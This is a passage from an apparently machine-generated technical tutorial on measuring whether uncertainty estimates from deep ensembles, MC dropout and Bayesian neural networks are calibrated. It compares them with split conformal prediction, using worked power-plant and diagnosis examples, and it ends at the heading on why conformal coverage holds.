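# Checking the calibration of neural-network uncertainty estimates against conformal inference

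## What it means for a network's uncertainty to be calibrated

A neural network trained to predict a number normally outputs only that number, but several families of methods add a measure of uncertainty. A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained from different random starts, and uncertainty is measured by how much their predictions disagree. MC dropout repeats the prediction with a single network, switching off random units each time. An approximate Bayesian network has a probability distribution over its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. All three can produce intervals with a percentage attached, but none guarantees that the intervals contain the true value that percentage of the time. Conformal inference, a statistical technique that sets its intervals from a network's errors on held-out data, guarantees the percentage on average, under one condition on the data.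 Researchers can therefore check the other methods against it.

Suppose a network uses the weather to predict a power plant's electrical output for the coming hour. It predicts 452 megawatts, with a 90% interval from 446 to 458, and the plant then produces 455. This one result can't show whether the 90% is right. Even an output of 461 would be consistent with it, since a 90% interval should miss one time in ten. The percentage describes many predictions together, so testing it requires many predictions. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (2023) mainly tests a method by running it on new cases with known outcomes and counting how often the 90% intervals contain those outcomes.

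### Coverage and width

A prediction interval is the range of numbers a method gives for one new outcome. *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* (2021) distinguishes it from a confidence interval, which should contain the true value of the underlying function (roughly, the plant's average output in such weather) rather than the next observation. If the outcome is a label, such as a diagnosis, the method gives a prediction set, a list of candidate labels.

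The nominal level, written 1 − α, is the share of true values that the intervals are meant to contain, and α is the permitted share of misses. For 90% intervals, α is 0.1. Coverage is the share they actually contain. Width is the length of an interval, or the number of labels in a set. The table applies these definitions to ten invented hours at the plant, with values in megawatts.

| Hour | Weather | Prediction | 90% interval | Actual output | Covered | Width |
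|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mild | 452 | 446–458 | 455 | yes | 12 |
| 2 | mild | 461 | 455–467 | 458 | yes | 12 |
| 3 | mild | 470 | 465–475 | 471 | yes | 10 |
| 4 | mild | 448 | 441–455 | 443 | yes | 14 |
| 5 | mild | 466 | 460–472 | 469 | yes | 12 |
| 6 | hot | 437 | 431–443 | 445 | no | 12 |
| 7 | hot | 433 | 426–440 | 430 | yes | 14 |
| 8 | hot | 441 | 435–447 | 436 | yes | 12 |
| 9 | hot | 429 | 423–435 | 420 | no | 12 |
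| 10 | hot | 435 | 430–440 | 438 | yes | 10 |

Eight of the ten outcomes lie in their intervals, so the coverage is 80%, and the average width is 12 megawatts. In symbols, for m test cases with inputs xᵢ, outcomes yᵢ and intervals C(xᵢ) running from l(xᵢ) to u(xᵢ):

coverage = (1/m) Σ 1{yᵢ ∈ C(xᵢ)}

average width = (1/m) Σ (u(xᵢ) − l(xᵢ))

The term 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Ten cases are far too few to judge coverage, because a method with 90% long-run coverage would cover the true value in eight or fewer of them about a quarter of the time.

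A method is calibrated when its coverage equals the nominal level. *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems* (Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman, 2021) uses the word slightly more loosely, for coverage of at least the nominal level, but adds that the best methods come as close to that level as possible. A method is over-confident if its coverage is below the nominal level and under-confident if its coverage is above it. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), which describes the calibration test in these terms, notes that passing it does not show that the model is correct.

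The gap between nominal and actual coverage can be large. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, measured the coverage of popular methods on nine regression datasets at a nominal level of 95%. On the power plant dataset, intervals from an ensemble of 40 networks contained only 40% of the outcomes, according to the appendix of the study's 2020 preprint.

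### Why coverage needs width beside it

If a method gives the interval from zero to the plant's full capacity for every hour, its coverage is 100% but the operator learns nothing. Dewolf and colleagues use the example of a method that always returns every possible value to explain why they report average interval width alongside coverage.

Requiring coverage of exactly 90%, rather than at least 90%, does not rule out uninformative methods. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes a method that ignores the training data and returns the whole range of possible values with probability 1 − α and the empty set otherwise. The whole range always contains the outcome and the empty set never does, so at α = 0.1 coverage is exactly 90%. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes a deterministic version,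 the "Trivial Predictor", which outputs infinite and empty sets in a fixed cycle. With nine infinite sets and one empty set in every ten, its running coverage returns to exactly 90% at the end of each cycle.

Both can be detected from the width of the intervals. If the plant can produce anything from 0 to 500 megawatts, the randomised method's intervals average 450 megawatts wide, compared with 12 for the network in the table. When two methods cover equally well, Kompa and colleagues advise preferring the one with narrower intervals.

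Comparing the widths of two methods' intervals means little unless the methods have equal coverage. On the power-plant data, the ensemble's intervals were 0.25 standard deviations of the outcome wide, about a quarter of the 0.98 for a Gaussian process (a Bayesian regression method that predates deep learning), but the Gaussian process covered 96% of the outcomes. Narrow intervals are also not always a sign of over-confidence. On a dataset about ship propulsion, Kompa and colleagues found that the Gaussian process covered 99.9% of outcomes with a width of 0.34, while linear regression covered 93.7% with a width of 1.56. The Gaussian process was, strictly speaking, under-confident on that dataset, but its intervals were far more informative than linear regression's.

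### Coverage on average and coverage at one input

The intervals in the table contain the outcomes for all five hours of mild weather, but for only three of the five hours of hot weather. The overall coverage of 80% doesn't show this difference, which would matter to an operator who cares about heatwaves.

Marginal coverage is coverage averaged over all inputs. Conditional coverage is coverage at one given input x:

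marginal: P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

conditional: P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α, for every x

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) distinguishes marginal from conditional coverage by what each averages over. Marginal coverage averages over both input and outcome, while conditional coverage fixes the input and averages over the outcome alone. Local coverage is between the two and is taken over a group or region of inputs, such as all hot hours.

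Conditional coverage implies marginal coverage, but not the reverse, as *CLEAR* (2025) points out. Suppose 80% of hours are mild and have 95% coverage, while the other 20% are hot and have 70% coverage. Marginal coverage is then 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, so the method passes a marginal test for 90% coverage even though its intervals miss the outcome in 30% of hot hours. *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* similarly points out that covering the right fraction of a test set does not guarantee that the individual intervals are right. Marginal coverage also depends on the mix of inputs. In a summer when half the hours are hot, the same intervals would cover only 82.5% of outcomes. According to *CLEAR*, conditional coverage would still hold after that change, provided that the outcomes at each given input keep the same distribution.

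Conditional coverage is a stronger property than marginal coverage, but width still matters. The method that returns everything or nothing at random ignores the input, so it has exactly 90% coverage at every temperature.

### Interval coverage and calibrated probabilities

In classification, "calibrated" more often describes probabilities than sets. For a yes-or-no outcome, Angelopoulos and colleagues define a model f as perfectly calibrated if P(Y = 1 | f(X)) = f(X). This means that 20% of the cases to which the model assigns a probability of 20% turn out positive. A model can meet this definition trivially too, by assigning every patient the overall rate of a disease, but it then cannot tell one patient from another.

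A common way to turn class probabilities into a prediction set, which Kompa and colleagues use, is to add labels from most to least probable until their probabilities total at least 1 − α. Suppose a network assigns 70%, 15%, 8%, 5% and 2% to five diagnoses. The first two total 85% and the first three 93%, so the 90% set contains three diagnoses and its width is 3. Coverage is the share of such sets that contain the true label.

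Calibration, in the form that Kompa and colleagues compare with coverage, concerns only the most likely label and its probability. A network can have either calibration or correct coverage without the other. If a network always gives its top label 99% and is right 90% of the time, its probabilities are over-confident, but its 90% sets hold only the top label and cover 90% of cases, as they should. If another network always gives its three labels 70%, 25% and 5%, and those labels are right 70%, 5% and 25% of the time, its top label is calibrated, but its 90% sets hold the first two labels and cover only 75% of cases.

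A label set built this way always contains at least the top label, so coverage cannot fall below the network's accuracy. On the MNIST images of handwritten digits, Kompa and colleagues found that an ordinary network's 95% sets contained the true digit 99.7% of the time, with an average of 1.03 labels per set. Coverage was this high mostly because the digits are easy to classify.

### Noise and model uncertainty

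A prediction can differ from the outcome for two reasons. Two hours with identical weather readings may differ in output, and this scatter is called noise, or aleatoric uncertainty. The network may also have learned the relation between weather and output imperfectly, for example because its training data included few hot hours. Uncertainty about the fitted function is called model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, distinguish the two by the effect of more data, which in principle reduces model uncertainty but not noise.

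Noise and model uncertainty do not always rise and fall together. *Integrating Uncertainty Awareness into Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2023) gives the example of a patient group that is poorly represented in a medical study but whose outcomes vary little. Noise is low in this group, but model uncertainty is high. An interval based only on the estimated range of outcomes would be narrow for these patients, even though the network has little data on them.

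Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the same variation may count as noise or as model uncertainty, depending on the chosen class of models and the inputs. For example, the effect of humidity looks like noise if the power-plant network has no humidity reading, but the network could learn it if a humidity sensor were added. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds contradictions in the whole scheme of dividing uncertainty into these two parts and proposes a replacement. An estimate of one part can also include some of the other. *Position* (2025), which argues that current methods for estimating model uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete, shows that when a model is strongly biased, the estimated noise exceeds the true noise.

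The outcome is a function value plus noise, y = f(x) + ε, so an interval for y has to account for both uncertainty about f and the scatter ε. In the 40-network ensemble with 40% coverage, each network output a single number, and the interval ran between the 2.5% and 97.5% points of those 40 numbers. That spread reflects disagreement about f but leaves out ε, which is probably much of the reason the intervals were so narrow. A coverage test measures only how often the interval contains y, so it cannot show which part is wrong, and an overestimate of one can offset an underestimate of the other. Good coverage is therefore no evidence that a method has separated the two correctly.

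### Training, calibration and test data

Checking intervals requires outcomes that were not used to make them, so the labelled data are usually divided into three sets. The training set is used to fit the network, and the calibration set, of n points, is used to set the size of the intervals. The test set, of m points, is used only to measure the intervals' coverage and width.

A network is fitted to its training outcomes, so its errors on them tend to be smaller than its errors on new cases. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2017), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, warn that intervals built from training errors can "grossly undercover". Using a separate calibration set to adjust the intervals avoids this, but that set cannot also serve as a test, because the adjustment itself produces the right coverage on it. In the procedure of *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's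 Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, the adjusted intervals cover exactly 1 − α of the data used to adjust them. The coverage guarantee no longer holds even if someone only uses the calibration set to pick which of two trained networks has the lower error, then sizes the intervals on the same points. Angelopoulos and colleagues set explaining why as an exercise.

The split helps only if the calibration points resemble the cases to come. Formally, they must be exchangeable, meaning equally likely to appear in any order. Data drawn independently from one source are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled pack, although each card changes the odds for the next. Hourly records from a plant whose turbine is wearing out are not exchangeable, because late records differ systematically from early ones. Shuffling the records before dividing them makes the calibration and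 test sets exchangeable with each other, so the test will look fine, but it doesn't make them exchangeable with next year's records.

### Conformal inference as a standard

Given exchangeable data, conformal inference ranks the errors on the calibration set and chooses a margin large enough to cover the required share of them. Lei and colleagues stress that the resulting marginal coverage holds for any data distribution and essentially any way of fitting the prediction function, while the length of the intervals depends on how good the fit is. A bad network therefore gets wide intervals but keeps its marginal coverage, which is why *Conformal Prediction* (2020), a review of the field, recommends conformal bands as a "diagnostic and comparison tool". Coverage can be checked directly against the nominal level, but conformal intervals also show how wide this network's intervals have to be, with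 these data, to reach 90% by a simple and dependable method. An ensemble has gained something useful from the disagreement among its members if it covers 90% with narrower intervals than these, but not if it needs wider ones. The conformal guarantee no longer holds when new data differ in distribution from the calibration data, and because it applies only to average coverage, it allows 95% coverage in mild weather and 70% in hot. Setting the margin separately for mild and hot hours would fix this unevenness, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this approach works for any groups of inputs fixed in advance. But where inputs vary continuously, as temperature does, no method can guarantee coverage at every input with intervals of finite length unless it assumes more about the data.

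## Getting testable intervals from ensembles, dropout and Bayesian approximations

Ensembles, dropout and approximate Bayesian networks each give a collection of predictions for one input, from several networks or from several versions of one network. Comparing these methods with conformal inference requires turning each collection into a 90% interval for the next outcome, and the interval's coverage depends heavily on how it is constructed.

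### From several predictions to one interval

Suppose the five members of an ensemble predict 9.8, 10.1, 10.0, 10.4 and 9.7 for the same input. Their average is 10 and their squared distances from it average 0.06, so the standard deviation is about 0.245. A normal distribution has 90% of its probability within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean, which gives a 90% interval of 10 ± 0.40. Dewolf and colleagues call this construction naive.

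Like the interval from the 40-network ensemble on the power-plant data, it leaves out the noise. If outcomes at this input scatter around 10 with a variance of 1, the interval covers only 31% of them. The remedy is for each member m to predict a noise variance σₘ²(x) as well as a mean μₘ(x). With M members and an average prediction μ̄(x), the total variance is

total variance = (1/M) Σ σₘ²(x) + (1/M) Σ (μₘ(x) − μ̄(x))²

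The formula adds the mean of the predicted noise variances to the variance of the predicted means. The sum is the exact variance of an equally weighted mixture of the members' distributions. If each member in the example predicts a noise variance of 1, the total is 1.06 and the interval is 10 ± 1.69. The table shows how this interval performs when the members' predictions of the noise and the mean are correct, and when they are not.

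| Case | Variance used | 90% interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' spread alone | 0.06 | 10 ± 0.40 | 31% |
| Total variance | 1.06 | 10 ± 1.69 | 91% |
| Total variance, members predict noise of 0.5 instead of 1 | 0.56 | 10 ± 1.23 | 78% |
| Total variance, true mean is 11 instead of 10 | 1.06 | 10 ± 1.69 | 75% |

Disagreement between the members makes up only 6% of the total variance here, so the interval's width depends almost entirely on the predicted noise. The last case is harder to detect from the members' predictions, because five networks that err in the same direction still make similar predictions.

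Software does not always add the noise. Lightning UQ Box's *Theory Guide*, which documents a library of uncertainty methods, defines predictive uncertainty as the spread alone for its basic ensemble and dropout regression models, but adds a noise variance for variational inference and the Laplace approximation. These outputs are different quantities, so they can't be compared directly. The guide's formula for variational inference with predicted noise also sums the noise variances without dividing by the number of samples. Taken literally, it would turn a noise variance of 1 into 20 with 20 samples.

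Label predictions don't need an added noise term, because each member's class probabilities already express noise. But the method of averaging those probabilities can change the prediction set. If there are two labels, and one member gives the first label 99% while another gives it 50%, averaging the probabilities gives 74.5%, so a 90% set must include both labels. Lightning UQ Box instead averages the scores that the network converts into probabilities. This gives the first label about 91%, so the set can include that label alone.

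### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, set out the standard recipe. Each network has two outputs, a mean and a variance, and training minimises the following loss (the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution, without its constant):

loss = ½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x))

Each network trains on the whole training set, but with its own random starting weights and data order. The recommended number of networks is five. An optional step adds copies of the training inputs, shifted by 1% of their range in the direction that raises the loss, to make the predictions smoother. At prediction time, the researcher computes the average and the total variance, then takes 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the average.

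Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested the recipe on 20 points from a cubic curve with added noise, and found that a learned variance estimated uncertainty better than the spread of networks that predict only a mean. They also tried training each member on a random resample of the data (bagging, or bootstrapping), but performance got worse. Such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct data points.

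For a fixed mean prediction, the loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error at that input. The learned variance therefore includes any systematic error in the mean as well as the noise. If the true noise variance is 1 and the mean is off by 0.5, the best-fitting variance is 1.25. Overfitting instead makes the learned variance too small for new cases, because a network that has partly memorised its training outcomes has small errors on them.

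Systematic error caused the inflated noise estimates in *Position*, by Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman. They trained an ensemble on artificial data in which one region had almost no noise but a function that was hard to learn. The members made the same errors in fitting the function there, so their noise estimates were high and their predictions differed little. The extra noise variance widened the interval, which limited the harm to coverage.

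The ensemble members share a training set, so their disagreement reflects the randomness of training and not the variation that would come from drawing a different sample of data. Jiménez and colleagues measured this gap by training networks on 20 fresh datasets, with 10 random starts for each. A ten-member ensemble captured only the variation between starts and so understated the full variance. Ensembles trained on resampled datasets also understated it.

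How much an ensemble misses probably depends on the task. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, separated the two sources in four classification tasks covering photographs, skin lesions and news articles. They measured model uncertainty by how much more uncertain the averaged class probabilities are than the individual members' probabilities. Resampling the data contributed between 0.21 and 0.55 times as much as training randomness, and ordinary ensembles recovered 83% to 94% of the training part. These figures suggest that an ensemble captures roughly 55% to 80% of the two sources combined. Jain and Bates use this to explain why ensembles work well, while *Position* calls them incomplete because of the same omission. Neither measure includes an error that all the members share.

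In regression, the ensemble's interval is centred on the average of its members. Averaging five independent networks cuts the variance due to random starts to a fifth, but the formula still adds the full variance between individual members. If that variance comes only from training randomness, the interval allows too much for training randomness and nothing for the choice of data. These errors may offset each other, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

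Adding ensemble members reduces the noise in the estimated spread more than it changes the estimate's average size. The formula divides by M, so it understates the variance between networks by a fifth on average with five members and by half with two. If the predictions are normally distributed, the standard error of the variance estimate is about 57% of the true variance with five members and 22% with 40.

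Anything that makes the networks more alike has a larger effect. Gillis and Trappenberg describe several less resource-intensive ensembles whose members share most of their weights, and report 2026 findings that the members of one, BatchEnsemble, compute nearly identical functions. They still call full deep ensembles the "de facto gold standard", but note that the advantage narrows once the individual members are properly calibrated.

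An ensemble's 90% intervals are calibrated at every input only if the predicted noise matches the real scatter there, the spread of the members' predictions matches the likely error of their average, and the combined errors are close to normal. Calibration on average is a weaker requirement, since intervals that are too wide at some inputs can make up for ones that are too narrow elsewhere.

### MC dropout

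Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting. At each training step, the network switches off randomly chosen units so that it cannot rely on any one of them. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed leaving dropout on after training and averaging T predictions for the same input. This method needs only one training run and works with any network already trained with dropout.

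The justification is mathematical. Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with dropout before every layer of weights amounts to fitting an approximation to a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that assigns probabilities to functions. In their formula the predictive variance is the variance of the T predictions plus a constant noise variance, 1/τ, where

τ = p l² / (2Nλ)

Here p is the probability of keeping a unit, N is the number of training points, and the weight decay λ sets the penalty on large weights. The length-scale of the prior, the distribution the model assumes before seeing data, is l. With p = 0.9, l = 1, N = 1,000 and λ = 0.0001, the noise variance is 0.22. Doubling the weight decay doubles it to 0.44. The formula doesn't use the network's errors, so the noise variance is right only if someone has chosen settings that make it so. The noise variance is also the same for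 every input. A common alternative, which Dewolf and colleagues describe, gives the dropout network a variance output and applies the total-variance formula to its T predictions.

Whichever version researchers use, they have to include the noise in the interval before testing its coverage. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) makes this point for the plain dropout band.

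The dropout rate directly changes the spread of the predictions. If a unit adds 10 to the output when it is on and nothing when it is off, its contribution has a standard deviation of 3 at a dropout rate of 0.1 and 5 at a rate of 0.5. The amount of training data affects this spread only through the fitted weights. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues raise the related objection that a sensible approximation to a Bayesian answer has to depend on the data. They find it more plausible to regard dropout as an ensemble with shared weights if nobody tunes the rate to the data.

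The dropout rate is also hard to tune. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) notes that each layer may need its own rate, depending on the dataset, and that there are no firm rules for finding it. A variant called concrete dropout learns the rates during training. *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) attributes much of the calibration gap between dropout and ensembles to sensitivity to the rate. The network's design also affects the spread of the predictions. Gal and Ghahramani plotted their results on atmospheric carbon dioxide with bands of two standard deviations for one type of unit, but needed eight to make the band visible for another. Making more predictions per input reduces the sampling error in the spread but does not correct its size.

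Studies disagree about whether the spread grows where data are missing. In the carbon dioxide experiment, dropout gave poor predictions far beyond the data, but their estimated uncertainty was high. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) reports a less favourable result on artificial data with a gap in the middle. A Gaussian process became more uncertain inside the gap, but the variance from dropout stayed about the same across the whole range, even though its errors in the gap were large. The dropout results also depended on the random seed.

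*Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) concludes that the dropout distribution fits the original model poorly and is "essentially non-Bayesian". Gillis and Trappenberg attribute narrow spreads more specifically to the thinned networks being highly correlated variations on one fitted solution. In *Adaptive Individual Uncertainty under Out-Of-Distribution Shift with Expert-Routed Conformal Prediction* (2025), Badkul and Xie found that 90% dropout intervals covered only 16% of outcomes on drug-binding data that differed from the training data.

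Dropout intervals would be calibrated if randomly dropping units happened to spread the predictions as widely as the network's likely error, and if the noise term were correct. Computing the intervals doesn't test either condition, so both have to be tested on held-out data.

### Variational inference, Laplace and sampling

A Bayesian network starts from a prior distribution over its weights θ. Training data D turn this into a posterior distribution, which gives more probability to weights that fit the data well:

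p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) p(θ)

The prediction for a new input averages over all weights in proportion to their posterior probability. In practice, the researcher draws S sets of weights, makes a prediction with each, and combines the predictions with the total-variance formula. Drawing the weights is difficult because nobody can compute the posterior of a realistic network exactly, and the methods differ in what they use instead.

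**Variational inference** chooses a simple family of distributions and finds the member closest to the posterior. The usual family gives every weight its own independent normal distribution, so training learns two numbers per weight instead of one. Training balances the fit to the data against the distance from the prior.

Treating the weights as independent can make the predicted spread much too narrow or too wide. Suppose two weights each have a posterior variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The closest independent normal distributions, by the measure variational inference normally uses, each have a variance of only 0.19. If the output is the sum of the two weights, its true variance is 3.8, but the approximation gives 0.38. If the output is their difference, its true variance is 0.2, and the approximation again gives 0.38. Errors that make the spread too narrow get more attention.

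Several settings affect the result, including the prior variance, the noise variance if it is fixed, and the factor that multiplies the distance from the prior in the loss. A larger factor pulls each weight's distribution towards the prior, which normally widens the spread. In the Lightning UQ Box guide, this factor defaults to 1/N for a dataset of N points, but users can also tune it by hand.

**The Laplace approximation** estimates uncertainty in an ordinary trained network's weights from how sharply the loss rises when they move. The flatter the loss, the more the weights could vary and still fit the data almost as well. The method places a normal distribution around the trained weights, with covariance equal to the inverse of the loss's curvature. It needs no retraining, and the most practical versions apply it to the last layer only.

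The prior adds to the curvature and matters most in flat directions. If the data contribute a curvature of 25 for a weight, its variance is about 0.04 whether the prior variance is 1 or 100. If the data contribute only 0.1, the same change in the prior raises the variance from about 0.9 to 9. Large networks have many weights that the data barely determine, so the choice of prior can change the interval substantially. Gillis and Trappenberg point out a further gap in a last-layer version, which treats everything the earlier layers have learned as certain.

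Sampling methods move through the space of weights so that, over a long run, they visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is the usual reference method, but it is slow. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, ran it for 50,000 iterations of 100 steps each on a network with a single layer of 50 units. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics takes less computation. It adds random noise to ordinary training steps, discards the early part of the run and keeps the later weights as samples. The spread of these samples depends on the step size and the length of the run. A run that stays near one solution captures only the uncertainty around that solution.

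This last problem is common to most of the approximations. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes the distributions in Bayesian networks as highly multimodal, which means that very different sets of weights can fit the data well. A Laplace approximation or a standard variational one covers a single peak. Deep ensembles start from several random points and tend to reach several peaks, and Gillis and Trappenberg say this is why they have performed better. SWAG, which takes little computation, fits a normal distribution to the weights visited late in training. It also covers only one peak, but combining SWAG distributions from several independent runs closes much of the gap with ensembles.

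More elaborate approximations have not reliably solved the problem. Yao and colleagues found that variational methods designed to capture dependence between weights did not necessarily come closer to the reference posterior. *Position* reports that every method tested gave lower estimates of model uncertainty than retraining on fresh data did. Richer Bayesian approximations gave larger estimates when data were scarce, but Jiménez and colleagues attribute this to a failure to learn the data rather than a better measure of variance.

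### When Bayesian intervals are calibrated

If the calculation were exact, and the model and prior correct, Bayesian intervals would have the right coverage in a particular sense. Suppose nature draws the weights θ from the prior and then generates the training data and the new outcome from the model. Given any training set D, the 90% interval C(x, D) contains 90% of the posterior predictive probability by construction. Averaging over all the training sets that could have arisen leaves the figure at 90%:

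∫ P(Y ∈ C(x, D) | θ) p(θ) dθ = 1 − α

The term inside the integral is the coverage when the true weights are θ. It can be above or below the nominal level 1 − α for any one θ, but its average over the prior must equal that level.

Suppose, for example, that power plants of one design differ from their rated output by an amount θ, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 megawatt. An engineer measures one plant for one hour, with noise of standard deviation 1 megawatt, and predicts the next hour's measurement. The exact Bayesian prediction is half the measured difference, and the 90% interval extends 2.01 megawatts either side. The interval covers about 93% of outcomes for a plant with θ = 0, 81% for a plant 2 megawatts above its rating, and 68% for a plant 3 megawatts above. Unusual plants are rare, and coverage over the whole population is exactly 90%.

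A wrong prior makes the average coverage wrong. If the standard deviation between plants is actually 3 megawatts, the same intervals cover only 72% of outcomes across the population. More measurements of each plant would reduce this effect, because the data would gradually outweigh the prior.

The Bayesian guarantee holds at every input x, which conformal inference cannot ensure, but only on average over functions drawn from the prior. The conformal guarantee averages over inputs instead, and it holds whatever the true function is. It is easier to check because a test set normally contains many inputs but reflects only one function.

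Neural networks rarely meet the Bayesian conditions. People seldom have real beliefs about millions of individual weights, and they usually choose a prior for convenience. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues warn that such priors can give unreasonable uncertainties. The model must also contain the true function and describe the noise correctly, so a normal distribution with constant variance fails if hot hours are more erratic than mild ones. More data reduces the effect of a wrong prior, but it does not fix a wrong model. Even the large-sample theory that would make the prior unimportant assumes that the model is correct and that the data can identify its weights. Jain and Bates rely on these assumptions in their own theorems, but concede that the assumptions look tenuous for deep networks. The Bayesian approximation adds further error.

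The experiments of Yao and colleagues show how hard it is to tell these failures apart. On one artificial dataset, chosen so that the prior suited the data, they judged the reference posterior to be calibrated, yet its 95% intervals covered 86% of test outcomes. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the data came from a single fixed curve rather than many curves drawn from the prior, and a third of the test range contained only two training points. On another dataset, with a gap in the training inputs, a variational-style approximation called probabilistic backpropagation gave far too little uncertainty in the gap compared with the reference. But it had the better test log-likelihood (−0.25 against −0.42), a score for how much probability a method gives to the actual outcomes, because the true curve happened to pass where it had put most of its probability. Yao and colleagues conclude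 that coverage has the same limitation, since a bad approximation can make up for a bad prior, and a wrong model can cause poor coverage even when the approximation is faithful.

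## Building the conformal reference and why its coverage holds

Ensembles, dropout and Bayesian approximations have to estimate noise and model uncertainty well for their intervals to be calibrated. Conformal inference takes its margin from the network's errors on the calibration set, without estimating noise or model uncertainty.

### Origin of the method

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) traces the method to work by Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik between 1996 and 1999. Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the theory in the 2005 book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*.

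The original version, full conformal prediction, has no separate calibration set. For each new input, it pairs the input with a candidate outcome, adds the pair to the training data, and retrains the model. It keeps the candidate if its error is not unusually large compared with the errors on the other data points, and repeats this for every candidate. Testing 500 possible values of a power plant's output for each of 1,000 hours would take 500,000 training runs, which is infeasible for most neural networks.

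In 2002, Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues removed the retraining by splitting the data into a training set and a calibration set (*Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression*). Lei and colleagues later developed this split form for regression, proved that its coverage can't be much above the nominal level, and introduced many statisticians to it. Angelopoulos and Bates call the split form the most widely used version of conformal prediction.

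### The procedure with 19 errors

The method needs a nonconformity score, a number that measures how badly an outcome fits the network's prediction. For a numerical outcome, the usual choice is the absolute error. The steps are then:

1. Train the network f on the training set alone.
2. Compute the score sᵢ = |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)| for each of the n calibration cases.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the margin q, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up.
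4. For a new input x, include every value y whose score is no larger than q. With absolute errors, this gives the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

Suppose the calibration set for the power-plant network contains 19 hours, with these absolute errors in megawatts, already sorted:

0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 3.0, 3.3, 3.7, 4.2, 4.6, 5.1, 5.9, 6.8, 9.4

For 90% intervals, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest error is 6.8 megawatts. If the network predicts 452 megawatts for the next hour, the interval runs from 445.2 to 458.8. With the absolute error as the score, all of this network's 90% intervals are 13.6 megawatts wide, because the same 6.8 megawatts is added to and subtracted from every prediction. Other scores allow the width to vary with the input.

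Papadopoulos and colleagues describe the last step as a test of each candidate value. A candidate belongs in the interval if more than 10% of the scores are at least as large as its own. An output of 446 would give an error of 6.0. Three of the 20 scores, or 15%, are at least that large (6.8, 9.4 and the candidate's own), so the interval includes 446. An output of 445 would give an error of 7.0. Only two of the 20 scores are at least that large, which is exactly 10%, so the interval excludes 445.

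A calibration set can be too small for the chosen coverage level. With eight points at 90%, k is ⌈9 × 0.9⌉ = 9, but there are only eight scores. The rule then sets q to infinity, so the interval includes every possible value. Finite intervals need at least nine calibration points at 90%, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%.

The absolute error also gives the same margin above and below the prediction. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (Hatstatt, Zhu and Sudret, 2026) describes a version for lopsided errors, which ranks the signed errors, yᵢ − f(xᵢ), and allows half of the misses at each end. With 19 points and a 90% level, the interval runs from the prediction plus the lowest signed error to the prediction plus the highest.

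### The same steps for labels

For a classifier, Angelopoulos and Bates define the score as one minus the probability the network gives the true label, so the score rises toward 1 as that probability falls toward 0.

Suppose a network chooses among five diagnoses, and the calibration set contains 19 patients with known diagnoses. As before, k is 18. If the 18th smallest score is 0.88, the network gave the true diagnosis a probability of at least 12% for 18 of the 19 patients. The prediction set for a new patient therefore contains every diagnosis that the network gives a probability of at least 12%.

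| Patient | Probabilities of the five diagnoses | Diagnoses in the set | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95%, 2%, 1%, 1%, 1% | first | 1 |
| B | 70%, 15%, 8%, 5%, 2% | first two | 2 |
| C | 35%, 25%, 20%, 13%, 7% | first four | 4 |

Adding up patient B's probabilities until they reach 90% would give a set of three diagnoses. That rule assumes the network's probabilities are accurate, whereas the 12% threshold is based on the probabilities the network gave to the true diagnoses in the calibration set.

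A set can also be empty. If the network were more accurate and the 18th smallest score were 0.4, the threshold would be 60%, and no diagnosis for patient C would reach it. An empty set always misses the correct diagnosis, but the method permits misses in 10% of cases. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (Boman, 2026) notes that empty sets tend to be common only when the permitted error rate is higher than it needs to be for the network.

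According to Angelopoulos and Bates, this score gives the smallest sets on average, but it tends to cover too few cases in hard groups and too many in easy ones. The choice of score affects how useful the sets are, but not their marginal coverage.

### Why the coverage holds

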